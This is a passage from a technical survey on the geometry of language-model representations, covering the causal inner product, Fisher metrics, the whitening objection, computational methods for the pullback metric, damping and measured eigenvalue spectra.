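for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Substituting for M gives Cov(γ) = BD⁻¹Bᵀ. If D is the identity, then M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary. In the four-token example this matrix is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]], and it turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), as required.

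The argument does not require D to be the identity. A symmetric matrix of size d has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and orthogonality fixes d(d−1)/2 of them, which leaves d, or 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these values, and they set D to the identity, which gives a simple formula. Under this convention, a steering step of length one spreads the logits across the vocabulary equally for every concept.

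Other choices of D keep the chosen concepts orthogonal and leave the steering direction for each concept's probe unchanged, but they change the concepts' relative lengths. This changes the angles between mixtures of concepts, so similarity scores between mixtures depend partly on the convention used to choose D. In the four-token example, the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "Queen" have a cosine of 0.71 under the conventional choice. Making the capitalisation direction ten times as long reduces it to 0.10.

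### The Fisher matrix at a uniform prediction

M measures the lengths of unembedding directions, which are probes, and the angles between them. The length of a displacement Δ of the final representation is defined as the length under M of the corresponding probe, Cov(γ)Δ. Its square is ΔᵀCov(γ)Δ, so the matrix for final representations is Cov(γ).

The softmax Fisher matrix H is also a covariance of the unembedding rows, but it weights each token by its current probability, while Cov(γ) weights all tokens equally. At λ = 0 every logit is zero, so every token is equally likely and the two matrices are equal. Using the causal inner product with D equal to the identity therefore means using the local Fisher metric of a uniform prediction everywhere. For activations in earlier layers, the matching formula is JᵀCov(γ)J, where Cov(γ) is fixed but the Jacobian J still depends on the input.

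This identity supplies a reason for the conventional D, since up to an overall scale no other choice gives the Fisher matrix at a uniform prediction. It also explains what the free parameters do. Imagine an ideal vocabulary with one word for every combination of d binary concepts, in which each concept adds its own vector u_k to the row. The softmax then treats the concepts as independent, and

H = Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) u_k u_kᵀ

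where p_k is the probability that concept k takes its second value. The inverse of this matrix is a causal inner product at every prediction, with a different D each time. The numbers that the convention fixes are, in this ideal case, the ones that the local metric takes from the input. Real vocabularies have gaps and many unrelated words, so in a real model a change of prediction can also alter which concepts are orthogonal.

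Language models normally make predictions that are far from uniform. In models that end with RMSNorm, the normalisation prevents λ from being zero. Cov(γ) also gives "king" and "queen" together a weight of one in 16,000 in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even in a sentence where one of them is almost certain to come next. To show how the frozen metric can go wrong, the table uses the three-token model to compare squared lengths and cosines for steps along h₁ and h₂ under the frozen metric and under the local one at three inputs.

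| | Frozen at the uniform prediction | Local, p = (½, ¼, ¼) | Local, p = (0.66, 0.01, 0.33) | Local, λ = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of h₁ | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.00009 |
| Squared length of h₂ | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00018 |
| Cosine of h₁ and h₂ | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.71 |

The frozen metric is a fair approximation at the first input, where all three tokens are reasonably likely. At the second input, it makes the squared length of h₂ about 22 times too large. At the third, where the prediction is nearly certain, it is wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

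### Tests in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the framework on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as the step from a verb to its past tense. Others included country⇒capital, four pairs of languages, and frequent⇒infrequent, which pairs common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs, and they estimated u_W as the mean difference between the two words in a pair.

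They first checked whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. They compared each pair with the direction estimated from the concept's other pairs, and used 100,000 random word pairs as a reference. For 26 concepts, the concept's pairs aligned with the estimated direction much more strongly than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Perhaps the parts of different things have too little in common for one direction to describe them all.

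Most of the 351 inner products between concepts were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks, one among the ten verb concepts and another among the language pairs. The capitalisation concept also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns, while French and Spanish have conventions similar to each other's.

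A further test used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The score λᵀu_W separated the two sets of passages when W was French⇒Spanish, but not when W was male⇒female. This supports the result about probes but does not test M, because the score does not involve M.

The steering test added multiples of Mu_W to the final representation in 15 contexts where "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the". The male⇒female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The capitalisation direction did the opposite, and the French⇒Spanish direction changed neither much. After "Long live the", a large enough step along the male⇒female direction made "queen" the most likely word and replaced "king" in the top five, which now included "lady" and "woman". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word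 became "woman".

The 15 contexts provide less independent evidence than 15 separate tests would. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are linear in λ, so adding αMu_W to λ changes them by αu_WᵀM(γ_queen − γ_king) in every context. The measured shifts are inner products between a concept direction and particular word pairs, much like the 351 inner products above. The lists of most likely words depend on the context, so they add more evidence.

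LLaMA-2 was also a poor model for deciding between the causal and Euclidean inner products. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product too. The causal inner product mainly removed the overlap between frequent⇒infrequent and many other concepts, and revealed an overlap between English⇒French and the two other language pairs that include French. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) provides a likely explanation. In the chat versions of LLaMA-2, the singular values of the centred unembedding matrix lie in a narrow range, so Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity and the two inner products nearly agree.

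The difference was much clearer in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. There the Euclidean inner product no longer reflected the relations between concepts, while separable concepts stayed nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which makes the origin of the unembedding space meaningful.

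### The whitening objection

Multiplying the centred unembedding rows by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) whitens them, meaning that their covariance becomes the identity. The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product of whitened vectors. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly orthogonal to one another, whether or not the model has learned anything about the concepts.

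*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) mainly extends the framework to categories without a natural opposite, such as "animal", by giving each a vector with a definite length. A set of categories then forms a polytope with one corner for each category. Park and colleagues also proved that hierarchies lead to right angles. For instance, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They checked these predictions in Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations.

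Golechha and colleagues ran the same code in cases where they thought such geometry should not appear. They first used words for emotions, expecting words for joy to have negative scores on the sadness axis, but the scores were spread around zero. They then made up five categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories also showed right angles and polytopes. Finally, they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one and found the same geometry.

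The three-token model, whose inverse covariance is [[6, 3], [3, 6]], shows how this happens. The steps from the third token to the first and second, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each have squared length 6 and their inner product is 3, so the angle between them is 60 degrees. Any other three unembedding rows that do not lie on a line would give the same angle, because whitening turns every triangle into an equilateral one. It turns any four rows that span three dimensions into a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular. In general, if the vocabulary has at most d + 1 tokens with rows in general position, the difference vectors of two word pairs with no word in common are exactly orthogonal, whatever the words mean.

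Hierarchies do not change this. Golechha and colleagues invent a category "blegg" with three tokens and a subcategory "lant" that contains just one of them. Suppose that the token vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and that each category's vector is the average of its tokens. The dot product of "blegg" with itself is ⅓, and so is its dot product with "lant". "Blegg" is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two, as the theory requires of a real hierarchy. (Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2 instead of zero, but averaging repairs the example.)

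Real models have more tokens than dimensions, about eight times as many in LLaMA-2, so only a weaker version of the exact result applies to them. Let g and g′ be the whitened rows of two tokens drawn independently from the vocabulary. Because the covariance is the identity, the mean of (gᵀg′)² equals the mean of gᵀg, which is d. A typical inner product is therefore about √d and a typical squared length is d. Their ratio, roughly the size of a typical cosine, is 1/√d. Golechha and colleagues derive the same figure for random vectors, but for whitened rows it holds in this average sense for any unembedding matrix, trained or not. No other inner product makes the ratio smaller, so whitening minimises the typical overlap across the vocabulary regardless of what the tokens mean.

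### What the evidence still supports

The baseline, 1/√d, is 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues point out that an inner product near zero between two separable concepts is evidence of separation only if it is clearly smaller than this baseline. A colour scale from 0 to 1 could not show such a difference. Values well above the baseline are more informative, so the blocks are stronger evidence.

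But some of the blocks could come from shared words. The directions from a verb to its "-s" and "-ing" forms both subtract the row of the plain verb. If all whitened rows were orthogonal and equally long, and both lists used the same verbs, the two directions would have a cosine of ½. If the lists shared only half their verbs, it would be ¼. The same applies to English⇒French and French⇒German if their lists share French words. A fair baseline therefore keeps the word lists and replaces the trained unembedding rows with random ones. Shared words are less likely to explain the overlap between capitalisation and the language pairs, so that overlap is better evidence that the geometry reflects something learned.

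The strongest result comes from the test with left-out pairs. In a random unembedding matrix, a new male–female pair would on average have no component along the direction estimated from the others. Trained models do show a shared direction, which the whitening argument does not explain. However, this is evidence for parallelism, which does not depend on an inner product. Parallelism also explains why steering along the male⇒female direction favours "queen" over "king", although part of that effect is built in if the pair was among the 11 used to estimate the direction. Whitening would by default produce the other steering result, the lack of an effect on "King" over "king".

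Golechha and colleagues go further and conclude that steering both ways is impossible in a space where opposites look orthogonal. That doesn't follow, because the direction from sadness to joy is the difference between their vectors, and one can add or subtract that difference even if the vectors are perpendicular. Words for opposite emotions also tend to appear in similar contexts, so there is little reason to expect their unembedding rows to point in opposite directions.

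The figure that the emotion test imitates may not be a strong test itself. A reader's comment under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* notes that the words for mammals help determine both the "animal" and "mammal" axes, so they would score highly on both in any case. A reply under an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, defends the framework by arguing that its contribution is to give concept vectors a magnitude. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as being about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. On present evidence, orthogonality under Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives little reason to choose that inner product.

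### Log-odds, probabilities and later uses

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues raise a different problem with the steering experiments, which is that differences between logits are not probabilities. Suppose that "king" and "queen" each have probability 0.1 and "monarch" has 0.8. Raising only the logit of "queen" by 3 does not change the log-odds of "king" over "monarch", but the probability of "monarch" falls to 0.28 and that of "queen" rises to 0.69. If "queen" had started at 0.0001, the same increase would have raised it only to 0.002. The frozen metric gives both steps the same length because it ignores the starting probabilities. Under H, the squared length per unit of logit is 0.09 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

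In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed inner product to all 28 pairings of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They accept the objection that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, so they interpret the exceptions to near-orthogonality, which follow known relations between languages. For instance, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separates French passages from Spanish ones.

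However, related languages also share spellings. "Casa" means "house" in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and a shared token creates overlap even between random vectors. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that such surface features may contribute. They also report that the languages of each family form a simplex, but any four vectors form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Steering moved the log-odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the generated text. This limited control is consistent with the gap between log-odds and probabilities, although they attribute it to tokenisation and the way each generated word affects the next.

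Nguyen and Leng's method aims to reduce the framework's dependence on word pairs. Truthfulness has no counterfactual pair of single tokens, and "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender because they are also neighbouring playing cards. Nguyen and Leng instead estimate concept directions from the activations that contrasting prompts produce. They divide each difference between activations by its length and sum the results, measuring length with either the Euclidean norm or Cov(γ). They apply Cov(γ) directly at intermediate layers, which in effect replaces the Jacobian with the identity and treats every activation as a final representation. In LLaMA-2 the choice of length hardly changed the directions, as expected from the narrow range of singular values. With these directions they also reproduced the "king" and "queen" steering results, without using the inverse covariance to convert a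 probe.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from the whitened space and represents a concept as the region where several attribute scores exceed their thresholds. For example, "bird" is the region where the scores for having feathers and laying eggs are both high. Whether a vector lies in such a region depends only on its probe scores, so the method relies less on the inner product than claims about angles do.

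In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues replace the fixed covariance with the covariance under the model's current probabilities, which is H. Their new method, dual steering, recomputes H after every step.

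## Computing the metric and checking it

The fixed metric Cov(γ) requires one computation per model, while the pullback Fisher metric G = JᵀHJ requires a new one at every activation. Forming the full Jacobian each time takes too long in a large model, but few applications require all of G. Measuring a step or an angle takes one product of G with a vector, and turning a probe into a displacement requires solving one linear system.

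### From a chosen activation to the full matrix

The first step is to choose a layer, a token position and an output. A common choice is the residual stream at the last position of a prompt, with the next-token prediction as the output. This choice also takes the least computation. Each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so changing the last activation doesn't affect the others, and only the last position has to be rerun through the remaining layers. A change at an earlier position reaches the prediction through attention, so the later positions have to be rerun too.

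The function to differentiate maps h to λ and includes the final normalisation. In a small model, automatic differentiation (the technique that computes gradients during training) gives J one row at a time, with one backward pass for each coordinate of λ, or 768 passes for GPT-2 Small. The probabilities and the unembedding matrix give H, and two matrix multiplications then give G. Picozzi found this direct method the faster way to obtain a spectrum for models with up to 1,024 coordinates.

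For Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, G would take up only 67 megabytes in single precision. The obstacle is computing it, which takes thousands of derivative passes, and Wang and colleagues needed G for 30 successive steps in each of several hundred steering cases. Memory can also run out when a task requires the metric at many points, such as computing shortest paths. In the image experiments of *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, the decoder's pullback metric did not fit into memory for this task.

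### Multiplying by G without building it

The product Gv equals Jᵀ(H(Jv)), and each of the three multiplications is possible without storing a large matrix.

1. Jv is the rate at which λ changes as h moves along v. Forward-mode differentiation gives it exactly. Wang and colleagues used a finite difference instead, because forward mode conflicts with the optimised attention code in large models. They ran the remaining layers from h + εv and h − εv, with ε = 10⁻⁴, and divided the difference by 2ε. This takes two partial forward passes and has an error of order ε².
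2. To multiply by H, compute how much each token's logit changes, subtract the probability-weighted mean, weight the results by the probabilities, and multiply by the transposed unembedding matrix.
3. Multiplying a vector u by Jᵀ takes one backward pass, which computes the gradient of uᵀλ with respect to h while u stays constant.

In the three-token model at p = (½, ¼, ¼), let v be a unit step along h₂. Then Jv = (0, 2), and the three logits change by 0, 2 and 0, with a mean under p of ½. Subtracting this mean and weighting by the probabilities gives −0.25, 0.375 and −0.125. Multiplying by the transposed unembedding matrix gives (−0.25, 0.375), and multiplying that result by Jᵀ gives (−0.25, 0.75, 0), the second column of G. Computing only the length of v requires no backward pass, because its squared length vᵀGv is the variance of the logit changes under p, here 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

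Converting a probe q into a displacement means solving (G + αI)x = q, where α is the damping. The conjugate gradient method does this by improving an initial guess in steps, each of which requires only one product with G. The number of steps depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of G + αI to the smallest. If α is a fraction c of the largest eigenvalue of G, this ratio is at most (1 + c)/c, however many coordinates the activation has. Picozzi calculates that with c = 0.01, at most 85 steps are needed to reduce the relative error in the equations to one in a million. This limit depends heavily on the strong damping. With c = 10⁻⁶, the same formula gives a limit of more than 10,000 steps, although solvers often finish well before reaching it.

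A randomised low-rank decomposition finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues and ignores the rest. Wang and colleagues multiplied G by 70 random vectors. G stretches the directions with the largest eigenvalues most, so the results lie mainly in the space they span. They then built an orthonormal basis from the results, applied G to it, diagonalised the resulting 70 × 70 matrix and kept 50 directions. This took 140 products with G, or 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward passes.

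This saved a lot of compute. Their 450 cases on Llama-3-8B took 10.8 GPU-hours, while 600 cases on the much smaller GPT-2 Small, where they recomputed the Jacobian at every step, took 31.4. On the larger models they also reused one Jacobian for all 30 steps. However, the decomposition is least accurate for small eigenvalues, and an inverse gives the most weight to directions with small eigenvalues.

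### Summing over fewer tokens

G can also be written as a sum over the vocabulary:

G = Σ_y P(y) g_y g_yᵀ

where g_y is the gradient of log P(y) with respect to h. Each token costs one backward pass, so the full sum is out of reach for a vocabulary of 100,000.

One remedy is to keep only the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. If the omitted tokens have total probability ε, and H_S and H_T are the covariances of the unembedding rows within the kept and the omitted tokens, then

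H = (1 − ε)H_S + εH_T + ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ

where d is the difference between the two groups' mean rows. Using H_S in place of H therefore makes the first term slightly too large and drops the other two. Directions that act only on omitted tokens appear to be null. At p = (0.66, 0.01, 0.33) in the three-token model, omitting the second token reduces the squared length of h₂ from 0.04 to zero.

The omitted tokens' share of the probability depends on the text. Picozzi kept 512 tokens, which held 90 percent of the probability on average, and in 94 percent of contexts even 1,024 tokens held less than 99 percent. Wang and colleagues report that 1,000 tokens accounted for almost all the Fisher information in their 8-billion-parameter models. But they had selected contexts in which the three most likely tokens held at least 70 percent of the probability, so their result may not apply to ordinary text.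 The Woodbury identity reduces the damped inverse to a system with one equation per kept token, so keeping 512 tokens requires 512 backward passes and solving a 512 × 512 system.

Another remedy is to draw tokens at random from the model's prediction and average g_y g_yᵀ over the draws. The average is correct in expectation but can be very noisy. At the same three-token input, 99 percent of draws give h₂ a squared length of 0.0004 and 1 percent give 3.92. The true value is 0.0396. The rare token has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 100 draws, and the estimate is then about a hundred times too small.

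Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, gets a better estimate from the same backward pass. The method multiplies each token's log-probability by the square root of its probability and by a random sign, then sums the results. If the square roots are treated as constants, the gradient g of this sum satisfies E[ggᵀ] = G. Every token contributes to every draw, and in the example each draw now gives h₂ a squared length between 0.029 and 0.051. Sun derives the method for network weights, but it also applies to activations because the matrix has the same form. The standard deviation of a squared length estimated from one draw is at most √2 times the true value, so averaging 200 draws reduces the error to about 10 percent or less. Estimates from sampled tokens have no such limit. The estimate of G from m draws still has rank at most m, so it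 is better suited to computing lengths than to inverting G.

The "empirical" Fisher matrix looks similar but measures something different, because it uses the gradient for the token that actually came next in the text instead of gradients for tokens drawn from the model's prediction. Many libraries compute it because training already produces this gradient. A single activation has only one observed next token, so the matrix has rank one and further sampling can't improve it. In the example, the empirical squared length of h₂ is 0.0004 if the text continues with the first token and 3.92 if it continues with the second.

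Sun bounds the error from using the empirical Fisher matrix in place of the exact one for the logits, diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. When the prediction is nearly certain, the exact matrix is close to zero, but the empirical one can be wrong by almost 2 (the square root of the summed squared errors) if the model assigned the observed token a low probability. The two matrices agree when averaged over a large body of text if the model's probabilities are correct, but they generally differ at a single input.

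### Damping

G has null directions such as h₃, and many more along which the output barely changes, so its exact inverse either does not exist or magnifies rounding errors. Adding αI to G fixes this. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ, the undamped inverse divides the probe's component by μ, and the damped inverse divides it by μ + α. This makes little difference where μ is much larger than α, but where μ is much smaller, the divisor is about α regardless of μ. Equal steps along all these directions then count as equally long, as in Euclidean geometry in the coordinates the network happens to use. As α grows, the displacement turns towards the probe's list of weights, and the method approaches the mismatched operation of adding a probe to an activation.

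The three-token model shows the dependence on coordinates. Here the probe reads only h₁, the damping is α = 0.1, and a second coordinate system replaces h₂ with 2h₂. The table gives every displacement in the original coordinates.

| Matrix inverted | Displacement along h₁ and h₂ | Ratio of h₂ to h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| G, undamped, in either system | (6.00, 2.00) | 0.33 |
| G + 0.1I, original coordinates | (3.62, 1.06) | 0.29 |
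| G + 0.1I, new coordinates | (3.38, 0.74) | 0.22 |
| G + 0.1R, new coordinates, with R transformed from I | (3.62, 1.06) | 0.29 |

In the last row, the matrix R starts as the identity and changes with the coordinates as G does. Picozzi tested this remedy on 12 prompts in the open language model Pythia-410M, changing the coordinates of the final representation with matrices that stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. With the transformed R, the damped direction matched the original with a relative error below 10⁻¹². With a new identity matrix in the new coordinates, the median relative error was 1.23, more than the length of the original direction, and the smallest was 0.54.

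The agreement in the first case follows from algebra, so it mainly confirms that the code was correct. The size of the error in the second case is more informative, because α was only 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue. Even modest damping can determine much of the result, though Picozzi, like Cain, chose how far to distort the coordinates.

Transforming R keeps the choice of R consistent across coordinate systems but doesn't justify it. Picozzi uses the identity in the network's own coordinates for most experiments and says that this choice is not canonical. Two alternatives are a Fisher matrix averaged over many inputs and the inverse covariance of the activations. Both transform correctly because they are computed from quantities that do.

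The amount of damping, α, also varies between studies. Picozzi typically sets it to 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue, while Wang and colleagues use the median positive eigenvalue. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues fall by more than a factor of a million within the first few hundred directions, so the median is probably thousands of times smaller than 1 percent of the largest. Unlike a fixed α, both rules adapt to a change of units that multiplies every coordinate by the same factor.

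Wang and colleagues also bound the error that damping introduces. If m is the smallest positive eigenvalue, the damped and undamped solutions differ by at most α‖q‖ / (m(m + α)). This bound is useful only when α is much smaller than m. If α is set to a median eigenvalue, which is far larger than m here, the bound is close to ‖q‖/m, the greatest length the undamped solution could have.

### Measured spectra

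The eigenvalues of G show how unevenly a network responds to changes in different directions, in the coordinates it was trained in. If s_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, the effective rank is exp(−Σ s_i log s_i). It is 1 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero and equals the number of coordinates when all the eigenvalues are equal. The table gives Wang and colleagues' medians, with the range of the middle half of the values in brackets. Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model about the same size as Llama-3-8B.

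| Model and layer | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest | Effective rank | Deviation from a scaled identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 9.5 × 10⁷ | 18.2 (14.0–25.4) | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 7.1 × 10⁷ | 28.6 (20.7–41.7) | 0.994 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 116.5 (39.3–151.5) | 0.978 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 131.0 (51.7–154.3) | 0.980 |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 1.2 × 10⁴ | 4.25 (2.58–7.67) | – |
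| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 4.0 × 10³ | 5.63 (2.91–11.22) | – |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 3.9 × 10³ | 4.45 (2.60–11.96) | – |
| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 3.15 (2.06–5.14) | – |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 1.8 × 10⁴ | 4.54 (2.28–6.64) | – |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 2.9 × 10³ | 6.07 (2.91–9.67) | – |

The effective ranks of GPT-2 Small and the 8-billion-parameter models are not comparable, so they don't establish that the larger models respond to far fewer directions. For the larger models, the effective rank describes only the 50 directions that the randomised decomposition kept, so it could not exceed 50, whereas GPT-2 Small's was 131. Wang and colleagues justify keeping 50 directions because the measured effective rank is much lower, which is circular. Averaging zᵀGz over vectors z of random signs would estimate the sum of all eigenvalues and show how much the other 4,046 directions contribute. The effective rank also depends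 on which contexts were selected. When three tokens hold most of the probability, two directions in the space of λ account for most of the differences between them, so a low effective rank is expected.

The ratios in the GPT-2 Small rows may also partly reflect the number format. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it can't resolve eigenvalues much below a ten-millionth of the largest, and ratios of 5 × 10⁷ to 10⁸ are at that limit. The effective rank and the deviation are more reliable because they depend mostly on the large eigenvalues.

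Picozzi measured the spectrum of H at the other end of the network. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues from rank 2 to rank 80 fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the fortieth was about half the twentieth. Later eigenvalues fell faster, with a median exponent of 1.73 instead of 1.

The likely reason is the distribution of token probabilities. If the centred unembedding rows γ_y − γ̄ were orthogonal, the eigenvalues of H would equal P(y)‖γ_y − γ̄‖². Sorted word probabilities fall roughly as the inverse of their rank. Real rows are far from orthogonal because related tokens cluster together, but the sorted values of P(y)‖γ_y − γ̄‖² still predicted the eigenvalues from rank 8 to rank 32 to within a factor of about 1.2 in nine models from families that Picozzi had not used to design the prediction.

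The two studies' results are consistent at the last layers. A spectrum of 768 eigenvalues in exact inverse proportion to rank has an effective rank of about 152, close to the 131 at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small. The effective rank is much lower at layer 3, which suggests that the layers in between concentrate the spectrum further through J. If the eigenvalues follow the inverse-rank law and the damping α is 1 percent of the largest, about a hundred directions have eigenvalues above α. In the remaining directions, the added matrix R contributes more than the Fisher matrix.

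### Comparing predicted and measured divergence

A direct test of the whole computation is to change h by a small step δ, run the model, and compare the measured KL divergence with the predicted value, ½δᵀGδ. Picozzi made 99 such comparisons across six model families, at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, and found a median ratio of 1.000. The predictions used only the metric at the starting activation and had no adjustable scale. Some ratios were well away from 1, which is unsurprising because the steps were the largest that still counted as local.

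Repeating the test with smaller steps helps identify a fault. For steps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 along h₂ in the three-token model, the ratios of measured to predicted divergence are 1.064, 1.033 and 1.017. The excess over 1 roughly halves each time the step halves, as it should when the only error is the third-order term. At earlier layers of a real network, this term also includes the curvature of the later layers. Picozzi found that including this curvature in Pythia-410M cut the error in the estimated third-order term by 95 percent.

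A ratio that settles at a constant other than 1 points to a mistake in the formula. Forgetting the factor ½ gives 0.5, and measuring the divergence in bits while predicting it in nats gives 1.44.

A ratio that becomes erratic as the step shrinks is a sign of limited numerical precision. The KL divergence is second order in the step, but it is computed from first-order differences in log-probability that nearly cancel. In single precision, a logit near 10 has a rounding error of up to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about as large as the whole divergence when the logits change by 0.001. The 16-bit format bfloat16, in which many large models run, has no numbers between 10 and 10.0625, so smaller changes can be lost to rounding. Low precision also makes inverses less reliable. When Picozzi solved for the same damped directions in bfloat16 and in single precision, the cosines between the two results were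 only 0.06 to 0.54 in absolute value.

The symptoms of leaving out the final normalisation depend on where the code omits it. If the normalisation divides the last activation by 20 and only the Jacobian omits it, predicted divergences are about 400 times too large. A test at the last layer catches this mistake. RMSNorm cancels any change in the length of its input, so a step along h should have almost zero length under G. If the code omits the normalisation from both the prediction and the measurement, their ratio is close to 1, but the metric describes a network without the normalisation. Comparing the code's unperturbed probabilities with the model's ordinary output reveals this second mistake.

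The choice of test directions also matters. A random direction has some component along every eigenvector, and the few with large eigenvalues dominate its length under G, so errors in the small eigenvalues go unnoticed. Those errors cause large errors in G⁻¹, so when the inverse will be used to convert probes into displacements, it is worth also testing steps along the resulting displacements. Checking the angle between u and v takes three measurements, along u, v and u + v, because uᵀGv = ½(‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²), where ‖x‖² = xᵀGx.

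## Removing directions that do not change the output

Damping gives null directions a length, but that length comes from the added matrix, not from any effect on the output. The alternative is to remove these directions before measuring distance. The result is called a quotient, in which two displacements count as the same if they differ only along null directions.

### Activations that count as one point

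Suppose n is a null direction, so Gn = 0. Adding n to a displacement v does not change its inner product with any displacement u, because uᵀG(v + n) = uᵀGv. Displacements that differ by a null direction therefore have the same length under G and make the same angles with other displacements, so we can treat them as one element of a quotient space. Only the zero element of this space has length zero, so G is a true inner product on the quotient and has an inverse there. In the three-token model, the quotient drops h₃ and keeps h₁ and h₂, and its matrix is the block of G for those two coordinates.

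The quotient groups together displacements that differ by a multiple of n. They all have the same first-order effect on the output, so there is no need to choose one from each group. Euclidean projection, which subtracts the component of v along n, selects the shortest displacement in each group, and which one is shortest depends on the coordinates.

A probe is well defined on the quotient only if moving along a null direction leaves its score unchanged. A probe for h₃ does not meet this condition, so the undamped equation Gx = q, which would convert the probe q into a displacement, has no solution.

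The null directions do not depend on how we measure change in the output. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so H is positive definite if the differences between unembedding rows span the space of λ. A displacement δ then has zero length under G exactly when Jδ = 0. JᵀJ and JᵀCov(γ)J have the same null directions as G, but they give different lengths to other displacements.

### Curved sets of equal output

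*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) extends the quotient from a single activation to a whole activation space. It uses a singular Riemannian metric, which can give nonzero vectors zero length. Two activations belong to the same class if a path of length zero connects them, and each class is one point of the quotient. The output cannot change along such a path, so all the activations in a class produce the same output.

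These classes are usually curved. Change the three-token model so that λ₂ = 2h₂ + h₃², and start again at h = (ln 2, 0, 0). The Jacobian is now

J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 2, 2h₃]]

and the null direction is (0, −h₃, 1), which turns as h₃ changes. At h₃ = 0 it is the third axis, and G is the same matrix as in the original model. But a step of 1 along that axis raises λ₂ from 0 to 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.107. The activations that share the starting output lie on the parabola h₂ = −h₃²/2, and the third axis only touches this parabola at the starting point.

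A path stays in the class only if it follows the null direction as it turns. The algorithm in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) does this numerically by computing the metric, taking a short step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, and repeating. It also reverses any eigenvector that points back along the path, because the sign of an eigenvector from a numerical solver is arbitrary. The table compares three ways of moving from h₃ = 0 to h₃ = 1 in the curved model.

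| Path | Final λ₂ | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| One straight step along the third axis | 1 | 0.107 |
| Ten steps of 0.1 in h₃, each along the current null direction | 0.1 | 0.00095 |
| Along the parabola | 0 | 0 |

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, applied the method to the input embeddings of BERT, a language model, and of a vision transformer. At each step they choose one of the null eigenvectors at random and move along it by one over the square root of the largest eigenvalue. In the curved model, with G as the metric, this rule would give a first step of 1.08 and a KL divergence of 0.15. They note that smaller steps follow the class more closely but take longer to cover the same distance, and that every step requires a new eigendecomposition.

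The null directions fit together into smooth classes only if G has constant rank, meaning that the number of null directions is the same everywhere. The curved model meets this condition, since its rank is always 2. If we drop the term 2h₂, so that λ₂ = h₃², the rank is 2 where h₃ is nonzero but 1 where h₃ = 0. At h₃ = 0, both h₂ and h₃ are null directions, but any movement along h₃ changes the output, so the class does not extend in that direction. In this model, activations with equal outputs can also be in different classes. For the same h₁, activations with h₃ = 1 and h₃ = −1 give the same λ, but every path between them crosses h₃ = 0, where the output is different.

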